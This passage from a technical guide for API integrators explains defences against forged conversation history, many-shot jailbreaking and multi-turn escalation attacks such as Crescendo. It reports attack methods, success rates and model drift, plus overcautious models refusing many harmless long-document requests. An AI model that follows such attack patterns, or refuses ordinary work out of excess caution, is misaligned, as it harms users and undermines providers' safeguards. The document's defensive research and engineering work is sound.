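For each block, the API compares the system prompt, the set of tools and every earlier message with what the caller originally sent. Each block also records the thinking block before it, much as each tag in the shop's chain depends on the previous one. A caller can therefore remove blocks from the start of the history, but removing one from the middle invalidates all the later ones. Anthropic lists which changes pass:

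| Change between two requests | Later thinking blocks |
|---|---|
| Adding messages at the end | Valid |
| Changing the token limit or other settings outside the prompt, tools and messages | Valid |
| Letting Anthropic's server shorten the history | Valid |
| Editing, deleting or reordering an earlier message | Invalid |
| Changing the system prompt | Invalid |
| Removing, renaming or editing a tool | Invalid |
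| Linking to an image that has since changed | Invalid |

By default, the API rejects a request that contains an invalid block and returns a 400 error (the standard web code for a faulty request) identifying the first block that failed. If the caller has chosen to have invalid blocks dropped instead, the API removes that block and all later thinking blocks, and the model answers without that reasoning. The response lists what the API dropped.

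The check does not cover every model or account. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, it applies to all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but only to accounts opened on or after 31 August 2026 on Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that Mythos 5.1 does not run it. Developers can also reach Claude through OpenRouter, a gateway company that passes requests on to several providers. OpenRouter's *Claude Fable 5.1 Migration Guide* states that edits which would fail at Anthropic's API succeed through OpenRouter. An integrator who wants to rely on the check should send a request with an edited history and see whether it fails.

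Anthropic says the check is mainly meant to hinder distillation, in which someone trains another model on a model's output, especially its reasoning, without permission. Without the check, a user could edit the conversation before an encrypted block of reasoning and get Claude to decrypt the reasoning and print it. Anthropic adds in its developer documentation that the check prevents callers from replaying reasoning under different and possibly hostile instructions.

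The check therefore protects the thinking blocks, and it authenticates the rest of the history only where a thinking block follows it. If a history contains no thinking blocks, the API has nothing to compare, so an invented plain-text conversation passes. Anthropic couldn't require a block in every assistant turn, because a genuine conversation may contain none. Callers can switch thinking off on Haiku 5.5 at most effort settings, and Anthropic's advice to callers who hit the error includes removing every block and trying again.

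### What strict checks cost honest integrators

Integrators edit histories for good reasons. Suppose the shop updates the current time in its system prompt with every request. On an account where Anthropic enforces the check, the first request that sends a thinking block back will fail, because the time has changed since the model produced the block. A request will also fail if the shop blanks out a card number that a customer typed by mistake, or adds a reminder to one request and deletes it from the next. The shop can leave the existing prompt unchanged and put the time or the reminder in a mid-conversation system message. The card number must be removed, so in that case the shop should let the API drop the affected blocks.

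Many products summarise the oldest turns of a long conversation and keep the recent ones word for word. The thinking blocks in the recent turns then fail the check because the history before them has changed. Anthropic recommends replacing the entire history with a single summary, which leaves no old blocks to check. Integrators who want to keep the recent turns can remove the thinking blocks from them, or let Anthropic's server do the summarising, which doesn't count as an edit. Removing blocks is a poor permanent solution, since Anthropic warns that it can significantly increase the number of output tokens, which the integrator pays for. Leaving the history unchanged also lets the API reuse more of its earlier processing, which makes requests cheaper and faster.

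Signature checks can also fail when nobody has edited the conversation. On 23 January 2026, months before the prefix check existed, Claude's API began rejecting valid thinking blocks from callers who moved conversations between Anthropic's own service, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex. Anthropic's *Elevated errors* (2026) advised callers not to mix the platforms until Anthropic had a fix. Some blocks from that night could still cause errors afterwards. An integrator that builds its own chain runs a similar risk whenever it changes its key or adds a server, so it should accept the old key while open conversations still depend on it.

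### Whether models notice inserted text

A model that recognised forged turns by itself would protect even services that accept any conversation history. In June 2026, Wang and colleagues, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute, examined how close models are to being able to do this. They used everyday questions of taste, since a model might refuse to continue a harmful text because of its content, without realising that someone else wrote it. They asked each question in seven wordings and kept only the questions that the model always answered the same way.

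They then inserted text in one of three places. In thinking tampering, they supplied the start of the model's reasoning, ending mid-sentence, and let the model continue. In direct-answer tampering, they supplied roughly the first 25 words of its visible answer. In past-round tampering, they invented a complete earlier reply and followed it with a user message asking for a final decision. Past-round tampering most resembles the forged refund promise.

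The detection rates given earlier for Claude Opus 4.5, 9% to 35% with no false alarms, are for insertions that contradicted its preferences. The 35% rate is for tampered reasoning. The study's other figures imply that the lowest rate, 9%, is for invented earlier replies, the kind of forgery that matters most here.

The model sometimes resisted the inserted text without identifying it. In 28% of the past-round cases, it returned to its usual preference but still said that the earlier reply was its own. Resistance depended mainly on whether the inserted text contradicted the model's preference, and the text's style had little consistent effect. A forged turn could therefore fail because it conflicts with the model's preferences, but an integrator can't rely on this to stop a forgery such as a polite promise of a refund, which may not conflict with them.

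In a separate test of 14 models, Wang and colleagues replaced assistant turns in existing conversations. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, rating a replaced turn as more suspicious than an original one about 80% of the time. But when the researchers only asked the models to continue the conversation, the models almost never mentioned the replacement, and only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever did. A shop's customers will not ask its assistant whether someone has altered its messages, so the shop would have to add that question itself.

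Warning models in advance about inserted text raised detection, but it also made them disown more of their own text. On transcripts of programming work, Opus 4.6 denied having written most of its own successful runs. Some models also relied on hidden tags that the testing software had accidentally left in certain messages, and their answers changed considerably when the researchers removed the tags. Detection also fell when the researchers showed a model examples of its own replies to imitate, which suggests that forgeries in the model's usual style would be harder to notice.

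## Limiting the effect of long contexts filled with examples

A many-shot attack works like a forged turn, but adds many invented replies to the history instead of one. The attacker fills the context window (the most text the model can consider at once) with invented dialogues in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, then adds the real request. Authenticating the history only partly prevents this, because the attacker can write the dialogues inside her own message, which the server will correctly label as hers.

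The attack uses in-context learning to counteract refusal training. The invented dialogues set a pattern of answering every question helpfully, however harmful it is. Each example makes the model more likely to answer instead of refusing, but a few examples are often not enough to get a harmful answer.

### Anthropic's 2024 study

*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus et al., 2024) was the first paper to measure the attack with hundreds of examples. Most of its tests used Claude 2.0, and some used GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B. The harmful requests covered violent or hateful statements, deception, discrimination, and regulated content such as drugs and gambling. Other tests checked whether the models would insult users or answer yes-or-no questions as a psychopath might.

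On Claude 2.0, the attack failed with five examples and worked consistently with 256. The share of harmful answers was still rising when the prompts reached nearly 70,000 tokens. On the personality questions, about 128 examples were enough for all five models to adopt the harmful behaviour.

The examples can be about subjects other than that of the final request, as long as they are varied. When the final question was about deception, examples from the discrimination category alone had no effect, but examples from every category except deception worked as well as examples about deception. An attacker can therefore get help on a subject without having harmful text about it.

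Anil and colleagues also found that the attack tended to need fewer examples on larger models in the Claude 2.0 family, probably because these models are better at in-context learning. The researchers then measured how models learn from examples in six harmless tasks, including trivia and logic questions, and found curves of the same shape as the attack's. This suggests that the attack uses the same mechanism as ordinary learning from examples. If so, it will be hard to remove one without damaging the other.

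### The power law

The curves follow a simple formula:

−E[log P(harmful answer | n examples)] = C·n^(−a) + K

- P is the probability that the model gives a particular harmful answer, and log is the natural logarithm.
- E is the average over many final questions and sets of examples. The left side is large when the harmful answers are improbable and falls towards zero as they become certain.
- n is the number of examples.
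- C sets the height of the curve. With one example, the value is C + K.
- a sets how quickly the value falls as the number of examples grows.
- K is the value that the curve approaches with an unlimited number of examples. The probability can never rise above e^(−K).

Suppose C = 8, a = 0.5 and K = 0 for a single harmful answer. With 4 examples, the right side is 8/√4 = 4, so the probability is e^(−4), or about 1.8%. With 64 examples, the right side is 1 and the probability is about 37%. With 256 examples, the right side is 0.5 and the probability is about 61%.

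Now suppose safety training doubles C to 16 and leaves a unchanged. The table compares this with training that leaves C at 8 but halves a. All the numbers are invented.

| Examples | Before training (C = 8, a = 0.5) | Higher curve (C = 16, a = 0.5) | Flatter curve (C = 8, a = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.8% | 0.03% | 0.3% |
| 16 | 14% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 64 | 37% | 14% | 5.9% |
| 256 | 61% | 37% | 14% |
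| 1,024 | 78% | 61% | 24% |

A test with only four examples can exaggerate the benefit of doubling C. The probability falls from 1.8% to 0.03% in that test, but an attacker can restore the old probability at any point on the curve by using four times as many examples. If the provider also extends the context window from 200,000 to a million tokens, the attacker has room for five times as many. Halving a protects less than doubling C against four examples, but much more against a thousand.

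Real values can be far higher than those in the table. They were around 100 or more in the study's insult tests, because the formula applies to the exact wording of a whole reply, and any one wording is very improbable. The formula therefore doesn't predict an attack success rate directly, but it lets testers see an attack getting stronger before it has produced any harmful answers.

### Why fine-tuning only delayed the attack

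Anil and colleagues first examined ordinary safety training, both supervised (the model imitates good answers) and by reinforcement learning (the model is rewarded for them). They then trained models to respond well to many-shot prompts containing up to ten examples. Each kind of training raised C, but none substantially reduced a or raised K. Anthropic's summary of the research, *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), reports that fine-tuning "merely delayed the jailbreak".

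A defense that only increases the number of examples an attacker needs may be enough for a model with a short context window, if that many examples don't fit. But the researchers found that combining the attack with another known jailbreak reduced the number needed, so an attacker can offset some of the increase.

Changing the prompt worked better. With 205 examples and a final question about deception, the attack succeeded 61% of the time. Adding demonstrations of refusals at the start of the prompt reduced this only to 54%, while adding written warnings before and after the prompt reduced it to 2%. Anthropic describes the successful methods as "classification and modification of the prompt", but the 2% result in the paper came from the warnings, so it does not show how well a classifier would work. The researchers did not determine how much the warnings would affect answers to harmless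 requests.

Later work suggests that the position of the added text explains much of the difference. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, added one fixed example of a refused request to many-shot prompts for Llama-3.1-8B. The attack success rate was 63.5% without the example, 58.0% with it at the start, 42.5% with it in the middle, and 4.2% with it at the end, after the attacker's question. Text just before the reply seems to have the most influence, and a refusal at the start is followed by hundreds of contrary examples.

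A smaller study challenges the finding that fine-tuning cannot flatten the curve. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 4,000 conversations, some harmless and some containing many-shot attacks that end in a proper reply. Half of the attacks used the model's real role markers and half used imitations. When the prompt contained 48 examples of an assistant insulting the user, judges rated 3% to 4% of the model's replies as appropriate before training and 97% to 100% afterwards. The curves became much flatter and in some tests stopped falling. The trained model learned a harmless pattern from examples as well as before, and it refused fewer harmless requests.

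Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the better result to the imitation markers in their training data. They did not test long attacks, because they worked within a context window of 8,192 tokens, although Llama-3.1 models accept up to 128,000. For one set of harmful questions, they estimated from the remaining slope that jailbreaks would begin again at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. On those questions, the training may have increased the number of examples a jailbreak needs without preventing jailbreaks altogether.

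### Whether content or length matters

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* that even harmless examples can make a model answer harmful questions, which should not happen if the attack is only in-context learning. They tested Llama and Qwen models with contexts of up to 128,000 tokens, filled with harmful dialogues, harmless dialogues, ordinary prose or meaningless text. The attack's success depended mainly on context length. Putting 128, 512 or 2,048 examples into the same space made little difference, and on the Llama models harmless dialogues worked at least as well as harmful ones.

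Most of these tests also included an instruction that encouraged the model to misbehave. With a safe instruction, the models mostly resisted until the context was close to its maximum length. So the experiments show that long text can strengthen an existing attack, but they are weaker evidence that length alone defeats safety training. *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (Shah, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adds some support for the claim about length alone. In its tests of three small open models and Gemini 2.0 Flash, harmless long text could by itself make models refuse less often, and the position of the request mattered.

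Content does matter in other experiments. The variety of the examples made a large difference in Anthropic's study. Kim and colleagues found no consistent benefit from variety, and suggest this may be because the two teams used different sources of examples. When Kim's team tested a Llama model before its instruction training, harmful examples worked and harmless ones did not, as expected from in-context learning. After that training, the model resisted harmful examples better but was more vulnerable to harmless ones.

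Chen, Zhang and colleagues examined the activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes text, in two small models. When one harmful example preceded a harmful question, the activations resembled those for other harmful requests. As the number of examples rose to 16, the activations moved steadily towards those for harmless requests. The researchers argue that the examples act like temporary fine-tuning on harmful data. Their derivation relies on an approximation that holds only for small changes, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

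The most likely explanation is that two effects add up. Examples of compliance make compliance more likely, and a long context of any kind can weaken refusals. A defence that searches only for harmful examples would not address the second effect.

### Models with very long context windows

Safety behaviour can change in either direction as the context grows. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave models harmful tasks to carry out with simulated tools, such as a web search, and added up to 200,000 tokens of irrelevant text. The refusal rate of GPT-4.1-nano, which accepts a million tokens, rose from about 5% without the added text to about 40% with 200,000 tokens. Grok 4 Fast, which accepts two million, refused about 80% of the tasks at first and much less often as the text grew. Its final rate is about 10% according to the paper's summary, but half the original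 according to the results section. GPT-5 refused most tasks at every length.

A lower refusal rate did not necessarily make a model more dangerous. At 200,000 tokens, Grok 4 Fast could no longer complete even the harmless versions of the tasks. GPT-4.1-nano also became much worse at harmless tasks, so some of its additional refusals may have resulted from the same decline. Testers therefore need to measure both refusals and completed harmful tasks at several context lengths. A few refusals came only after the model had begun using its tools, when it might already have done some harm.

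Chen, Zhang and colleagues report that the many-shot attack succeeds about 10% of the time against GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, the success rate rose with the number of examples, reaching 10.7% and 12.1% with 256. These models resist the attack much better than the small open ones, but it still has some effect. The exact figures should be treated with caution because the paper is inconsistent about how many examples it used. For Qwen2.5-7B, its main table gives 39.5% with 32 examples, but a later test gives 22.0% with 32 and reaches 39.5% only with more.

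Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash accept about a million tokens, and 256 short examples fill only a few percent of that. All the models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier. An integrator using a newer model should run its own tests at the longest context its product allows.

### Capping the length of a conversation

Anthropic says that limiting the context window is the simplest way to prevent many-shot attacks entirely, but it preferred a solution that let users keep the benefits of long inputs. An integrator can still set its own limit, as the shop does.

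Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that an example takes about 125 tokens. The shop's limit of 500 tokens per message therefore leaves room for four examples, fewer than the five that failed on Claude 2.0. But a customer could fit 120 examples into 30 messages, so the shop also needs to limit her total text in a conversation. A total of 3,000 tokens would allow about 24 examples, and few people with a broken kettle will need more text than that. The cap reduces the risk without eliminating it, because she could use shorter examples or combine them with another jailbreak.

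A length cap is a much bigger problem for a product that works with long documents. A 50,000-word contract is roughly 65,000 tokens, close to the longest attacks in Anthropic's study, so no cap can admit the contract and exclude those attacks. The integrator could split the contract and ask about each part separately, but the model might then miss a definition on page 3 that changes the meaning of a clause on page 90.

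Setting the limit per user reduces this drawback. Anonymous visitors can have a low limit, while customers with verified accounts and a reason to upload long files get a higher one. The server should apply the limit to everything a user supplies, including attachments and text that tools fetch from the user's links. Some honest new customers will have to wait for approval before they can use the product fully.

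### Separating documents from the dialogue

An integrator that accepts long documents can keep them separate from the conversation. The server puts each document in a JSON object inside a user turn, as it would an imported chat history, and adds the user's question separately. It also prevents any text in the document from becoming a real role marker.

The closest evidence for this measure comes from Ackerman and Panickssery, who tested attacks that had to use imitation markers because the host had removed the real ones. Even without fine-tuning, the model then replied appropriately to 99% or 100% of the harmful questions. The protection was much weaker against insults, with only 27% to 46% of replies appropriate. The researchers suspect that the attacks failed because their small model didn't recognise the imitation markers as a dialogue, and a larger model might. When Anil and colleagues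 replaced the usual speaker labels on Claude 2.0, the attack seemed to become more effective, and the slope hardly changed. Separation therefore isn't a sufficient defence by itself.

Integrators can preserve a document by leaving its speaker labels as ordinary text inside the JSON object. If they deleted everything that looks like a speaker label, the model could no longer tell who said what in interview transcripts, plays and customer-service records.

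The server can also place a short reminder after the document, since text near the end has the most influence. The single refusal example that Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested added only about 0.05 seconds on Llama-3.1-8B and lowered scores on two tests of long-document work by 0.2 to 0.7 points across four models. The integrator should still check its own product, because a refusal example placed just after a question about a contract might lead the model to refuse that question too.

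### Scanning the whole context

An integrator can run a safety classifier, a separate model that scores text for prohibited content, on the entire request. But the classifier's scores are unreliable when it processes a long text in one piece.

*LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested 15 classifiers on short harmful passages hidden in harmless encyclopedia text. As the total length grew from 256 to about 32,000 words, the share of harmful passages they detected fell by an average of 50 percentage points. Llama Guard 3's detection rate fell from 66% to 15%. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b had the smallest drop, from 84% to 69%. Six of the classifiers showed a similar decline when the surrounding text came from real chat conversations.

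Detection fell mainly because harmless text diluted the harmful passage. The classifier's attention spreads over the whole input, so a short harmful passage contributes less to the decision. When Chen, Wu and Hu filled the whole text with copies of the harmful passage, detection fell by only 18 points, compared with 51 when harmless text surrounded it.

The remedy is to divide the text into chunks of at most 512 words, scan each one, and flag the request if any chunk is harmful. When chunk sizes were adjusted to the length of the text, six classifiers' average detection rate for many-shot attacks rose from 74% to 100%. That test contained only attacks, so it didn't measure false alarms. On a mix of harmful and harmless texts, the F1 score, which reflects both missed attacks and false alarms, rose from 65 to 82 out of 100. A team that hosts its own classifier can instead adjust the parts of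 the model that attend most to harmful passages, which requires less computing but gave a smaller improvement.

Chunking causes more delay and more false alarms for legitimate users. The 50,000-word contract makes 98 chunks of 512 words. If the classifier wrongly flags one harmless chunk in a thousand, and its errors are independent, it will flag about 9% of harmless contracts of that length. The integrator can send flagged files to a slower, more accurate check instead of rejecting them immediately. The integrator can also save each chunk's result so that a second question about the same contract doesn't require another full scan.

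Chunking also fails when each part is harmless and only the combination is harmful. The model that answers the request may miss this too. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested two safety-trained versions of a small reasoning model. Both responded safely every time when the context stated the harmful aim outright, but less reliably when they had to piece it together from fragments. The safety training also raised the share of harmless requests refused from 1.6% to 41.2% in one version and 36.4% in the other. Users with long documents would notice these refusals every day, so an integrator should measure how often a more cautious model refuses ordinary files before choosing it.

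## Handling escalation and drift over many turns

Even if an integrator stores the history, controls the role labels and caps the length of messages, a user can still lead the model step by step to an answer that it would refuse if asked directly. This can happen in a genuine conversation, where the model wrote every assistant turn itself. Long conversations can also go wrong when nobody is trying to mislead the model.

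### How escalation works

In an escalation attack, the user starts with an innocent question close to a prohibited subject and asks for slightly more each time. Each message looks harmless on its own. Later messages often refer to what the model just wrote, so the user may never have to name the prohibited content. Each answer also becomes part of the conversation history, so the next request departs less from the preceding text. A many-shot attack does something similar with invented dialogues in one prompt, but in an escalation attack the model's replies are real, so the server has no forgery to detect.

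Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024), in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, named their version of this attack Crescendo and measured how much the earlier turns contribute. They tested Llama 2 70B with a three-step conversation that ended by asking for a paragraph containing a swear word. The model usually starts its reply with "Sure" when it complies and "I" when it refuses, so they could estimate the chance of compliance from the probability of the first word.

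The second request had a 36.2% chance of success on its own and a 99.99% chance after the first. The third had a 17.3% chance after the second alone and a 99.9% chance after both earlier requests. When the researchers kept the earlier turns the same but reworded the third request to name the word instead of pointing back to the model's answer, its chance of success fell below 1%.

They also added the model's previous answer one sentence at a time. Compliance became more likely as the text grew, except where a sentence mentioned that the word was controversial. Leaving out the most influential sentence did not stop the rise, so the answer as a whole seems to matter more than any one sentence. The task is mild and the model dates from 2023, but the experiment isolates the effect of the model's own words better than a success rate could.

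### The 2024 studies by Microsoft and Scale AI

Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft first ran the attack by hand on seven systems, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude 3. The ten tasks ranged from a profane rant to a recipe for an illegal drug. With up to four attempts per task, they succeeded in 69 of the 70 combinations of system and task. When a model refused, they usually edited the question and sent it again. A server can detect this kind of rollback by tracking each conversation's latest position.

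The researchers then automated the attack. GPT-4 wrote each question in response to the last reply, for up to ten turns, and could reword refused questions up to ten times. GPT-4 also judged the results and checked its own judgements, and the researchers read the highest-scoring answers.

On 50 harmful requests with ten runs each, Crescendo's average success rate was 56.2% on GPT-4 and 82.6% on Gemini Pro. The best of four rival attacks reached 40.0% and 42.4%. If a request counts as successful when any of the ten runs works, Crescendo's rates rise to 98% and 100%, but the best rivals' rates also rise, to 86% and 92%. An attacker who is willing to retry therefore gains less from Crescendo than the averages suggest. The researchers reconstructed one rival, the many-shot attack, with substitute examples, and their version may have been weaker than the original.

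Human attackers did even better against models with special defences. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, hired experienced testers for the data company Scale AI. The testers used a plain chat window and could not edit or prefill the model's replies. They tried 240 harmful requests on Llama 3 8B under four defences. Up to three testers attempted each request, with 30 minutes each, and human reviewers and GPT-4o checked the successes.

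The testers succeeded on 70.4% of the requests against a defence called CYGNET, whose developers had reported a 0% success rate for automated attacks. Against the other three defences, the testers' success rate was 20 to 65 percentage points higher than the combined rate of six automated attacks. Of the successful conversations, 91.6% needed more than one turn. The published collection of successes has 2,912 user messages in 537 conversations, or about five per conversation.

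Li and colleagues advise caution in comparing people with software, because the set-ups differed. They also had no group of testers limited to a single message, so the study can't separate the benefit of extra turns from that of a skilled person who reads each reply and adjusts.

### Comparing single-turn and multi-turn results since 2025

*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) tested circuit breakers, a defence that works on a model's internal activations to prevent harmful output. In an earlier study, single-turn attacks succeeded against this defence 3.8% of the time on average. In the 2025 tests, automated Crescendo attacks with up to ten turns and ten rewordings succeeded 54.2% of the time. The researchers conclude that the defence doesn't carry over well to conversations. The exact gap is uncertain because the two figures come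 from different studies and the model that scored the conversations did not always apply the researchers' definition of success. They therefore ran five attacks by hand to confirm that the method worked.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6, a large commercial model. Anthropic's policy experts wrote 98 test cases in ten areas, such as weapons, cyberattacks and influence operations. Each case specified the tactics and aim of a conversation. Another Claude model played the user, varying features such as persona and tone, and Anthropic ran each case ten times. Every case had its own scoring rules, and a conversation passed only if Opus 4.6 responded appropriately throughout.

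The card gives both kinds of result for child safety:

| Model | Harmless responses to single harmful requests | Appropriate throughout a conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.95% | 96% (± 3) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99.91% | 99% (± 2) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.65% | 98% (± 2) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99.88% | 96% (± 3) |

All four models did worse in conversations, but the columns come from different tests. Part of the gap also arises because one bad reply fails a whole conversation. If a conversation has eight replies and failures are independent, a model that behaves appropriately in 99.5% of replies passes about 96% of conversations.

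These rates are far better than those of the 2024 models, though the attackers and requests also differed. The transcripts suggest that the improvement came partly from Opus 4.6 often describing the direction of the conversation. In a test about files for a 3D-printed firearm, it listed how the requests had changed from turn to turn and declined to help with the next one.

The model was weakest at the start of a conversation, before the user's purpose was clear. In some biology cases, it gave more detail than necessary in the early turns, although Anthropic judged the information too general to enable harm directly. In another test, the model refused to help create fake accounts and later answered a legitimate question about focus groups. That answer was appropriate for the stated purpose, but it may still have given the user more to misuse. Anthropic ran these tests itself with a simulated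 user, and Scale AI's results suggest that skilled people would find more failures.

### Drift without an attacker

Microsoft met the problem soon after it added a chat feature to its Bing search engine in February 2023, when users reported strange responses in long conversations. Microsoft explained in *The new Bing & Edge* that very long sessions could confuse the underlying model, and it limited users to five turns per session and 50 per day, counting a question and its reply as one turn. Its data showed that most people found their answer within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Comeau (2023) reports in *Microsoft Is Now Limiting Bing Chat Questions* that Microsoft announced the limits on 17 February and raised them four days later to six turns per session and 60 per day.

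OpenAI described a more serious version in *Helping people when they need it most*, a post about users in distress published on 26 August 2025. The news article *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”*, which also covers a lawsuit over the teenager's death, quotes OpenAI as saying that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" in long exchanges. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT correctly points to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages gives an answer that violates its safeguards.

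Performance on ordinary tasks also suffers over many turns. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split each of 600 complete instructions, for tasks such as programming, database queries and arithmetic, into pieces. A simulated user revealed at most one piece per message. In one problem about a boy making snowballs for a fight, the first message asks only how long he needs, and later messages add how fast he makes them, how many he wants and how fast they melt.

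Across 15 models and more than 200,000 conversations, scores were on average 39% lower when the instruction was split across several messages than when the models received it all at once. Listing the same pieces in a single message lowered scores by only about 5%, so splitting the instruction had removed little information. Scores fell even when the instruction was split across just two messages. The drop came mostly from inconsistency. Over ten runs of the same task, the models' best results fell by 16%, while the gap between their good and bad runs more than doubled.

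The effect depends on whether the turns build on one another. Laban's team tested two models on a translation task in which each message added two sentences to translate, and the performance of both models barely dropped. A shop assistant that answers separate questions about a kettle and a toaster should therefore have less trouble than one that helps a customer plan a whole kitchen over ten messages.

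*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) looked for drift inside three open-weight models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). The researchers had each model play 275 characters, from consultant to ghost, and recorded its activations. They subtracted the average of these activations from the average for the model's normal behaviour, which gave a direction they call the Assistant Axis. A reply's position along it indicates how closely the model is keeping to its usual role as an assistant.

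They then ran 100 simulated conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas. The models stayed close to their usual role when helping with code or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. In individual cases, Qwen endorsed a user's growing belief that they were awakening an AI mind, and Llama failed to recognise that a distressed user was in danger.

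When Lu's team gave Qwen a character to play and then asked it a harmful question, distance from the assistant role correlated only moderately with harmful answers. The angel and demon characters were about equally far from that role, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Replies close to the assistant role were very rarely harmful.

### Three explanations for drift

Early instructions may lose influence as text accumulates after them. An earlier study cited by Lu and colleagues found that models stopped following a persona from the system prompt within a few turns, as they paid less attention to the prompt. But an instruction's age can't be the whole explanation, because Laban and colleagues found that models relied most on the first and last turns of a conversation and neglected the middle.

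A model may also try to stay consistent with its own earlier replies. Laban's team tested two ways of repeating what the user had said, on four of the tasks. The scores are out of 100:

| How the user gave the instruction | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| As a list of pieces, in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One new piece per message | 50.4 | 59.1 |
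| One new piece per message, repeating all earlier pieces | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One new piece per message, then a final message listing all of them | 66.5 | 76.6 |

In the last row, as in the second, the final message contains everything the model needs. GPT-4o still scored about 14 points lower and GPT-4o-mini about 18 points lower. Forgotten instructions can't explain the difference, because the final message repeats them. That leaves the earlier conversation, including the model's own attempts, as the cause. Laban's team found that models guess at a full answer too early and then rely on the guess. The attack in the Llama 2 swear-word experiment exploited the same dependence on earlier replies.

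Models may also adapt to the user's tone and beliefs. Lu and colleagues found that the content of the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. So the latest message seems to matter more than the model's previous position, and a conversation can also drift because the user's messages are changing. In one test, Qwen began by playing a dealer in inside information and answered unethical questions. After a series of ordinary how-to questions, it returned to its usual range and refused the next harmful request half the time.

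The three explanations can all be true. Consistency has the best evidence for practical tasks, because the comparison changes little besides the history. The evidence for adaptation is strongest in emotional conversations, but it comes from simulated users and three models without reasoning training. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that the models in Laban's results misread what the user intended rather than lost any ability. They report that a method for correcting this misreading significantly reduced the losses. Their account fits the table, since a model that misreads an incomplete request will also produce a wrong early answer to build on.

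### A check that sees only one message

Suppose the kitchen shop runs a competition in which customers guess a mystery product out of 240. The assistant may give hints but mustn't reveal the answer. The shop adds a check that blocks any hint that would leave fewer than ten possible products. One customer asks four questions, and the true answer to each is yes:

| Question | Products that fit this answer alone | Products that fit all answers so far |
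|---|---|---|
| Does it plug in? | 60 | 60 |
| Is it for making drinks? | 40 | 12 |
| Does it hold more than a litre? | 50 | 5 |
| Is it red? | 24 | 1 |

A check that evaluates each exchange separately allows all four answers, since each one on its own leaves at least 24 products. The customer then knows the answer. A check that covers the whole conversation counts the products left after each answer. The first two answers reduce the count from 60 to 12, and the check blocks the third because it would leave five.

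Real conversations rarely contain anything so easy to count, so the check is usually another model that reads the transcript and judges what the user would have obtained if the next reply were sent. It needs the assistant's turns as well as the user's, because a message such as "make it more detailed" means nothing without the reply it refers to. It will also make mistakes that a narrower check would not, such as refusing a third hint to a customer who only likes guessing games.

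### Comparing the remedies

Turn limits are the easiest remedy to implement, but little evidence supports them. Microsoft explained why it introduced its limits, but that explanation doesn't show how well they work. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (2025), an overview of adversarial testing, argues that models which keep little history are inherently more resistant to Crescendo. This is plausible, but it is inferred from how the attack works rather than from test results.

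A turn limit would probably have to be very low to work. The shop's limit of 30 exchanges controls its costs but still allows attacks that need ten turns or fewer, and the models Laban tested already did worse after two. A limit of five would stop some attacks, but it would also interrupt customers with complicated orders, and an attacker could try again in a new conversation. In a service for people in distress, an abrupt cut-off could do harm.

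Restating instructions works better, but only partly. Repeating the user's earlier information in every message recovered about 18% of GPT-4o's lost points and 31% of GPT-4o-mini's. The repeated information concerned the task, so these results don't show how well repeating a safety rule would work. Repeating one may help, because warnings and refusal examples near the end of a prompt had a large effect in the many-shot studies. If each exchange in the shop's chat takes 1,000 tokens, a 100-token reminder in every turn adds about a tenth to the input.

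For ordinary work, restarting has the strongest support. Laban and colleagues advise users to ask the model to summarize everything they have told it, then take the summary to a new conversation. In the table, GPT-4o scored 90.9 when the pieces were in one fresh message and 59.1 when they were spread over a conversation. But the fresh message contained a complete and accurate list. A summary written by the model in the old conversation may repeat its mistaken assumptions, so the shop should build the summary from the customer's statements and the order records, and let the customer correct it. Restarting requires one extra request and loses some detail.

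A restart can also remove the model's earlier replies, which an escalation attack depends on. But this removes the evidence of escalation too, so the server should keep the full transcript for its safety check. The summary must also preserve anything that affects safety, such as an earlier mention of self-harm.

*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2026) describes updates that help ChatGPT notice risk as it emerges over time. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI Improves ChatGPT to Recognize Harmful Intent Over Time*, the system uses safety summaries, and in tests on GPT-5.5 Instant, safe responses improved by 52% in cases where a user might harm others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. These figures measure change from an earlier rate, so they don't by themselves show how often the model still fails.

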